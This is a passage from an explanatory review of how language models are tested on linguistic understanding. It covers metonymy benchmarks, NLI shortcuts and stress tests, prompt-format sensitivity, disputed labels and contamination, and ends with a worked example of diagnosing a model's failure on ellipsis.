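Pedinotti and Lenci tested interpretation instead. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector that changes with the context. If BERT interprets "bottle" as wine in "The guest tasted the bottle", the vector for "bottle" should resemble the one for "wine".

Each of their 509 items has a metonymic sentence and a literal one, such as "The man raised the bottle", along with a paraphrase of the word in each. In the first experiment, a model passed an item if

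sim(*bottle* in "tasted the bottle", *wine* in "tasted the wine") > sim(*bottle* in "tasted the bottle", *bottle* in "raised the bottle")

where sim is cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. BERT passed 41% of the items. A model based on statistics about typical events passed 87%.

That comparison put BERT at a disadvantage, since two occurrences of "bottle" tend to have similar vectors simply because they are the same word. It also favoured the other model, which builds its vector for "bottle" partly from typical objects of "taste" that often occur with bottles, such as wine and beer. That model represents "wine" in the same sentence in much the same way, so the two vectors are likely to be similar.

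The second, fairer experiment tested whether "bottle" was closer to "wine" in the metonymic sentence than in the literal one, using a vector for "wine" from a separate sentence about a wine steward. BERT passed 64% of the items and the other model passed 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pedinotti and Lenci also used a masked word test, in which BERT assigned a higher probability to the literal word than to the metonymic one 59% of the time. In "The guest tasted the ___", for example, the two words were "wine" and "bottle". This is weak evidence about metonymy, since the metonymic word was not in BERT's input.

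### ConMeC

Place names are only a small part of metonymy, and Pedinotti and Lenci's sentences are short and simple. Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, built a larger detection test from 6,000 Wikipedia sentences containing common nouns. Metonymies are scarce in ordinary text, so they searched for likely candidates:

1. They took 368 noun-verb pairs, such as "glass" and "sip", from Pedinotti and Lenci's metonymic sentences.
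2. They had Llama 3.1 8B suggest alternatives, such as "mug" and "gulp", which brought the total to 4,397 pairs.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences in which the noun and verb of a pair were grammatically linked, and found 108,408.
4. They sampled 1,000 sentences for each of the six patterns.

Two people then labelled every sentence and settled their disagreements. Their initial agreement was 0.83 overall, ranging from 0.75 for possessions to 0.94 for places. They labelled 1,715 sentences (28.6%) as metonymic.

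The prompted models first put the noun into a category, such as container or place, and then followed instructions written for that category. "Voting" in the table means the researchers ran a model several times and took the majority answer. They fine-tuned BERT on four-fifths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns concern metonymic sentences.

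| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "literal" | 71.4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, voting | 66.5 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, voting | 79.4 | 61.9 | 76.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.6 | 75.6 | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.6 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the sentences are literal. A model that never detects a metonymy scores 71.4%, more than the small Llama model reached with any prompt. Precision is the share of the sentences a model calls metonymic that really are, and recall is the share of metonymic sentences it finds. F1 combines them:

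F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the better measure because a model must find metonymies without raising too many false alarms to score high. It also changes the ranking, putting the larger Llama model slightly ahead of GPT-4o, though GPT-4o had only one run. Always answering "metonymic" would give an F1 of 44.5%, and the small Llama model barely beat that.

F1 also depends on how common metonymy is in a dataset. In a single run, the larger Llama model scored 63.3% on ConMeC and 72.7% on Pedinotti and Lenci's sentences, and BERT scored 75.2% and 81.9%. Ghosh and Jiang attribute the lower scores to ConMeC's longer and more complex sentences, but metonymy is also less common in ConMeC than in the older set, where half of the sentences are metonymic. With the same error rates on a version of ConMeC that was half metonymic, the models would have scored about 74% and 81%,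 so the difference in balance could account for nearly the whole gap.

### New patterns

Ghosh and Jiang checked whether BERT had learned a general notion of metonymy by training it on five patterns and testing it on the sixth. The table shows its F1 on metonymic sentences.

| Pattern tested | Trained on all six | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Container | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| Producer | 57.7 | 29.6 |
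| Product | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Place | 81.6 | 60.5 |
| Cause | 73.6 | 40.6 |
| Possession | 72.5 | 39.7 |

BERT had mostly learned the individual patterns. When trained without any container metonymies, it found only 17.4% of them, although 86.5% of the sentences it labeled metonymic were in fact metonymic. The drops for products and places may be smaller because these two patterns are similar, with the noun often standing for people in both.

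Ghosh and Jiang argue that prompted models generalise better because they don't need labelled examples of each pattern. But their prompts described four of the patterns, for instance by asking whether the meaning had shifted from a container to its content. On causes and possessions, which had no specific instructions, both GPT-4o and Llama did much worse than the fully trained BERT. The prompted models seem to have depended on descriptions of the patterns much as BERT depended on examples.

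### Misunderstanding or a different threshold

A model can understand a sentence and still give it the "wrong" label because its threshold for calling a use metonymic is too high or too low. The results suggest that GPT-4o and the larger Llama model differed mainly in this threshold. Their precision and recall imply that Llama labeled about 2,100 sentences metonymic and GPT-4o about 1,350, when the right number was 1,715.

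Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "yes" with a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of metonymic sentences that a model labels correctly, *F* is the share of literal ones that it wrongly calls metonymic, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that guesses scores 0. For the ConMeC results, the formula gives about 1.6 for the larger Llama model, 1.7 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for BERT. Llama and GPT-4o could therefore distinguish metonymic from literal sentences about equally well, even though their recall differed by 17 points.

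The small Llama model had more basic trouble telling metonymic sentences from literal ones. With one general prompt, it found 91.6% of the metonymies but also labeled three-quarters of the literal sentences metonymic. The two-step prompt with voting lowered recall to 52.8% and greatly reduced the false alarms. The model's *d*′ was about 0.7 both times, so the second method changed its threshold without improving its ability to distinguish the two.

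The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. For "He also enjoyed a glass of whisky or wine while relaxing", both Llama and GPT-4o wrote that "glass" referred to the drink, but Llama answered "metonymic" and GPT-4o answered "literal". The official label was "literal", because the annotators didn't count a container as metonymic if the sentence also named its content. Llama interpreted the sentence correctly but failed to apply this rule, which was in its prompt.

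Another sentence calls a man one of the "most cited" European social scientists. The annotators labelled "scientist" as metonymic because people cite a scientist's work. Both models labelled it literal because the word refers to the man himself, which is also reasonable. BERT had an advantage in such cases because it had learned from thousands of labels how these two annotators decided.

Other errors look like real misunderstandings. One sentence describes people arriving by helicopter while "a full stadium is cheering for them". GPT-4o explained that "stadium" meant a concert venue, but the word refers to the people inside, and the sentence doesn't mention concerts.

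*Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) found a similar mixture of causes behind disagreements between a model and human coders about metaphor. Many involved borderline cases, including some between metaphor and metonymy, and the study concludes that no universal cut-off exists for calling an expression metaphorical.

Some newer models score higher on metonymy detection. On the 2026 *MetFuse* sentences, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 93.9%. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B found only 51.9% of the metonymies, but 95.8% of the sentences it called metonymic were correct, which is consistent with a strict threshold for applying the label. However, the test may be too easy. Its literal sentences have subjects such as "the researchers", which the metonymic versions replace with nouns such as "the laboratory". A model could get most of the answers right just by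 checking whether the noun names a person.

### Logical metonymy and the tests of 2026

Researchers have tested interpretation more often for logical metonymy, in which the reader has to supply an event. Chen and Yavaş (2026), in *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, give the example "I finished the pizza". "Finished" requires an activity, so the reader infers eating. The event can be uncertain. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) points out that "I started a new book" may be about reading or writing.

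These tests usually have a model predict the missing verb. Chen and Yavaş's review of earlier work describes mostly poor results for BERT and similar models, some of which did little better than simple word statistics. *Context Effects on the Interpretation of Complement Coercion* (Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in Norwegian and found that they generally did better when the context suggested a particular event. People often disagree about the missing event in natural sentences, so a test that accepts only one verb will count some good answers as errors.

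No test published in 2026 appears to ask models directly what a metonymic noun in a text refers to, but two come close. One, *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026), used 2,000 images that suggest a concept, such as a canvas and brushes for an artist. Models chose which of four concepts each image evoked. The best model scored 65.9% and people scored 86.9%. Many of the answers are abstract words, such as "age" for a picture of an old man, a child and an hourglass, so some errors may come from the choice of concepts rather than from missing the association.

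In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) used text and invented nouns that no model could have memorised. In one story, Jim rinses, corks and lifts a "glempkit", so it must be a container, and then he sips it. In another, he blends and spreads a "tropmir", so it must be a substance, and then he chips it. The model chooses the more natural-sounding story. The first is expected, because English speakers readily use a container's name for its content but rarely use a substance's name for its container.

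GPT-5.4 made the expected choice in 75% of the 60 pairs, compared with 90% for familiar nouns such as "bottle". Two human annotators averaged 94% on the invented nouns. Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can interpret the new words from context. The result fits that conclusion, but a model might also prefer the first story because sipping is more ordinary than chipping a substance. Asking "What did Jim drink?" would test the interpretation directly.

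## How failures are interpreted

A model can fail a test item that it understands, as Llama did when it correctly interpreted "a glass of whisky" but gave it the wrong label. Since 2018 researchers have read failed tests in five main ways:

- The model lacks the ability and has been relying on shortcuts.
- Its training data never called for the ability.
- It has the ability, but the format of the test hides it.
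- The expected answer is wrong or disputed.
- The cause doesn't matter, because users will meet the failure anyway.

A failure can have several explanations at once, but they call for different responses. For example, more training won't help if the label is wrong.

### Shortcuts

The best evidence that a model lacks an ability is a shortcut that predicts which examples it will get wrong. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found such shortcuts in NLI data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

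The clues came from the way people wrote the examples. Each online worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many used a word such as "nobody" or "never" to make a contradiction, or replaced "dog" with "animal" to make an entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment for a picture of two running dogs was "There are animals outdoors."

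Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. That model probably used the clues in the hypotheses, but it must have used the premises too, because a model that relied on the same clues alone would have got almost none of the hard examples right.

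*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets and recommended it for all new datasets. The hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of the ten, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the label in NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' data than on SNLI, so the models may write hypotheses with similar patterns.

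A stress test uses examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) added "and false is not true" to the hypotheses in MultiNLI's development set. The added words are always true, so the correct label stays the same, but a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction may change its answer. Another test added "and true is true", which contains no negation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the six models.

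| Model | Original | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on MultiNLI | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Word representations, ignoring order | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

The middle column works as a control for the last column, which Naik and colleagues call a negation test. The best model lost 27 points when the added clause had no "not" in it and only about 8 more when it did, so most of the loss came from the clause's strangeness.

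HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests more specific predictions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates to check whether models use three shortcuts.

| Shortcut: assume that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
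| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs, and BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, got nearly all of those right. On the other half they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing between the two labels would give 50%. For pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT always wrongly predicted that the first sentence entails the second.

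HANS isn't easy for people either. Online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the premise entailed the hypothesis (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike the models', didn't match the shortcuts.

### Gaps in the training data

A model may use a shortcut because nothing in its training penalised it. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation. BERT does well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for the judge and lawyer examples, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information.

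When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, the models did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT handled new sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis followed from the premise, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added data, where no passive sentence had a hypothesis that followed.

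Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced inoculation in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They briefly retrained each model on the types of example it had failed, a method that monotonicity researchers later adopted. They then retested the model on both the original test and the difficult one, which they call the challenge set, and describe three outcomes.

| Original test | Challenge set | Likely explanation | Case |
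|---|---|---|---|
| stays high | rises to about the same level | the original training data lacked such examples | "and false is not true" |
| unchanged | stays low | the model can't adapt | spelling errors |
| falls | may rise | the two datasets conflict, or one has its own shortcut | reasoning about numbers |

A recurrent network recovered more than 90% of its lost performance on the negation test after extra training on only 100 examples. Extra training hardly helped with spelling errors, even when the researchers gave the network a way to read individual letters.

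The number test shows why the original score matters. After training on 100 examples, the network did as well on that test as on ordinary MultiNLI, but its MultiNLI score had dropped substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labelled "neutral", so three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off with questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved RoBERTa on altered questions but made it worse on the original ones.

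The good result on negation is similarly suspect, because a network can pass that test just by learning to ignore "and false is not true", which does not help it interpret "The pharmacy is not open on Sundays". Rapid improvement is evidence that a failure is easy to train away, but tests on other negated sentences are needed to show whether the model has learned anything about negation.

A lack of improvement can also be misleading. RoBERTa's early failure to learn the oLMpics task of finding the oldest person was probably due to the training method, which left most of the network fixed.

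### Formats that hide an ability

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to tests, giving the example of a child who fails a question about someone else's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. It also points out that comparing models with people can be unfair, since human participants often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

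*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing the same knowledge. A tester can measure directly whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Or the tester can quote that phrase in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The prompt requires the model to report on a sentence as well as process it.

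Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on predicting words, judging which events are plausible and recognising grammatical sentences. Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with those probabilities. Models also did better when the prompt included both sentences of a minimal pair than when it included only one. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

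The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees with applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long anyone waits, so its mistakes are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples and written reasoning can correct a model's errors. Their reply has become stronger as models have begun to reason at length before answering.

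Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models' answers about language predicted their own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. They found little evidence that models can report their own linguistic knowledge. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six pretrained models on five NLI datasets. On four of the five, the models did badly with no worked examples and much better with one. A single example can hardly teach a model what entailment is, so the scores without examples must have understated what the models could do.

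Measuring probabilities directly works well for testing grammar, but a sentence's probability also depends on what people tend to write. This is why BERT's low probability for "tree" after "A robin is not a" proved little. Direct measurement also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. OpenAI removed most of this access for one of the GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

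Another approach examines the model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Holmes* (2024), by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, combines 208 datasets on word structure, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, it trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct labels from a model's internal representations of the examples. If the probe does well, the representations must contain information about the labels.

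Waldis and colleagues probed 59 models and found that the probes did better on word structure and syntax than on meaning, reasoning and discourse. Larger models generally did better, but even 70-billion-parameter models that read only from left to right represented words less consistently than 110-million-parameter models that read in both directions. This may be partly because a left-to-right model has to represent each word before it has seen the rest of the sentence. Instruction tuning helped with word structure and syntax and had mixed effects elsewhere.

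A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so a probe that succeeds where a prompt fails shows only that the information is present. Changing the model's internal activity and seeing the answer change, as Yoon and colleagues did with negated questions, is better evidence that the model uses the information.

### Disputed answers

A model can also fail because the answer key gives a single label to an item on which people disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected many judgments of the same NLI pairs. People often kept disagreeing even with more ratings or more context, so carelessness couldn't explain the disagreement.

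Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the mistakes that Llama 3.1 405B made on MultiNLI and found that every one was open to interpretation. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The official label is "neutral", but the model and 66 of 100 people answered "entailment".

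They then rescored the models on pairs that 100 people had labelled, using the majority's label instead of the official one. This changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels and 25% of the SNLI labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MultiNLI, official | MultiNLI, majority | SNLI, official | SNLI, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
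| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |

Disputed labels account for some of the errors, but even the largest model disagreed with the majority on about three pairs in ten. These pairs were unusually contentious to begin with, and the model was much more accurate where people agreed. On contentious pairs, it might make more sense to compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers than with a single right answer. By that measure, larger models were closer to people than smaller ones were, but still much further from them than one group of people was from another.

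Scores on the datasets still separated the models, despite the disputed labels. On almost all of the datasets, the 405B model beat the 70B, which beat the 8B. No model reached 70% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers set out to fool earlier systems. But the models date from 2024 and had no instruction tuning, so the results don't establish that NLI datasets can separate the best models of 2026.

The expected answer can be debatable even when the researchers chose it deliberately. For the proviso problem, linguistic theory and ordinary readers favour different labels. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and asked whether the man hunted the deer. The strictly correct answer is "not necessarily", but the only options were "yes" and "no",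 and the researchers counted "no" as right.

People gave the expected answer to only 37% of these questions, compared with 95% of simple ones such as whether the deer ran into the woods. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model, averaged 78%. The conditions weren't equal, because people saw the sentence one word at a time and models saw all of it. Still, a model's errors on this test are poor evidence that it lacks an ability that people have.

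The misleading clause order must have caused some of the errors, because the debatable answer doesn't explain them all. Models did better when the same clauses came in the other order ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), although the question and the expected answer were the same. They also made more mistakes with the misleading order when they had to split the sentence into two, a task with no yes/no question.

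### Failures that reach users

Someone who relies on a program to sort complaints has no reason to care whether it misreads "not" because of its architecture, its training data or the prompt. On this view, attributing a failure to performance doesn't excuse it, because users depend only on how the program performs.

The character that separates worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a new line, can change a model's score substantially. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and changed nothing else. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the separator was enough to put any of the compared models in first place. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more stable than the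 8-billion-parameter one.

GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". It averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the score with "?" was an extreme case that most users would never encounter. How much a failure matters in practice depends on how often it occurs, which test suites usually don't measure. One exception is the false-presupposition study that weighted its scores by how often real questions contain a false assumption (13%).

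The cause of a failure also matters to developers fixing it. Telling Qwen which separator the prompt used raised its MMLU score by 14.2 points without retraining. A developer who attributed the low score to a lack of knowledge would have tried a far more expensive fix.

### Why success is ambiguous too

High scores can depend on format as much as low scores do. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what, and asks each question in two equivalent versions. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% accuracy with chains of four and 73.1% with chains of 1,024. With the longer chains, it answered both versions correctly in 56.8% of pairs and only one in 32.7%. If its errors on the two versions had been independent, it would have answered both correctly in about 53% of pairs, so at this length a correct answer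 to one version was a weak predictor of a correct answer to the other.

Models can also answer correctly without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three exams. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options.

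The simple classifiers of 2018 could only get such a result if the data contained clues, but a reasoning model can get it in other ways. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' explanations and found some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When the models tried to reconstruct the ARC question, they got its meaning right in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and 9% of those where they didn't. Guessing a missing question takes knowledge. However, some models may have remembered the question from training, and a written explanation doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

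Contamination, where a model has memorised test items, is hard to measure. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions online with their answers. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe key names indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The results by subject imply a drop of 11.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. As with the paraphrases in *WinoWhat*, the new wording may simply be harder, because a reader has to work out which name the description stands for.

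The most striking figure reported, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation, is probably much too high. It counts every question for which a model could restore a hidden word or most of a missing wrong option, and language models are good at filling gaps even in text they have never seen. Models reproduced the exact wording of a missing wrong option 14.2% of the time, which is stronger evidence of memorisation.

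Contamination doesn't always raise scores. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, so they could search all the training text. In four of the five NLI datasets, a large share of the examples shared a run of eight words or word pieces with that text, but this had almost no effect on accuracy. They suspect that the overlap was mostly in the premises, which come from public sources and don't reveal the label.

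When a model does well on general benchmarks but badly on a controlled test, the benchmarks may be less trustworthy than the test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) makes this argument about Llama 3 70B, which scored 93.0% on the harder part of ARC but struggled with tasks in invented languages. The paper suggests that some benchmarks don't measure the ability people take them to measure. No model could have memorised the answers in an invented language, but the unfamiliar format could have hidden some of the model's ability.

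### Diagnosing one failure

A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a hospital wants a model to read short notes, and a test of ellipsis includes 200 items like "Ana called the doctor because Ben didn't. Did Ben call the doctor?" The model gets 124 of them right, or 62%.

1. **Check the labels with people.** Ten people answer every item. They nearly all agree with the answer key on 160 items but are divided on the other 40, which have the form "Ana called the doctor before Ben could". Ben may have called later. The tester drops these 40, of which the model got 16 right. It now has 108 out of 160, or 67.5%, so disputed labels explain little of the failure.
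2. **Run the matched control.** As in Hardt's paired test, the tester spells out the missing words: "Ana called the doctor because Ben didn't call the doctor." The model gets 152 of the 160 right (95%). It can handle the names, the word "because" and the question, so the trouble is with the ellipsis. A score of 110 would have pointed to something else.
3. **Vary the wording.** Four versions of the question give between 104 and 118 right answers. The wording makes some difference, but none of the versions comes close to the control.
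4. **Allow written reasoning.** The model now gets 144 right (90%). It can usually recover the missing words if it writes them down first, which rules out a complete lack of the ability.
5. **Retrain briefly.** The tester trains a copy of the model on 100 new items, all with "because", and tests it without written reasoning. Half of the 160 test items use "because" and half use "although". The model had got 54 of each 80 right. It now gets 76 of the "because" items and 58 of the "although" items, and its score on an ordinary reading test hasn't changed.

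The model seems to have mostly learned one sentence pattern, since its score on the "although" items rose only from 54 to 58, which could easily be chance. If the tester had used only "because" items in the last step, the result would have looked like a gap in the training data that 100 examples could fill. More varied training examples might work better, and the tester would need a third conjunction to check.

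The hospital doesn't have to wait for that. It can turn on written reasoning now, which reduces the errors from 52 in 160 to 16, and then decide whether misreading one note in ten is acceptable.
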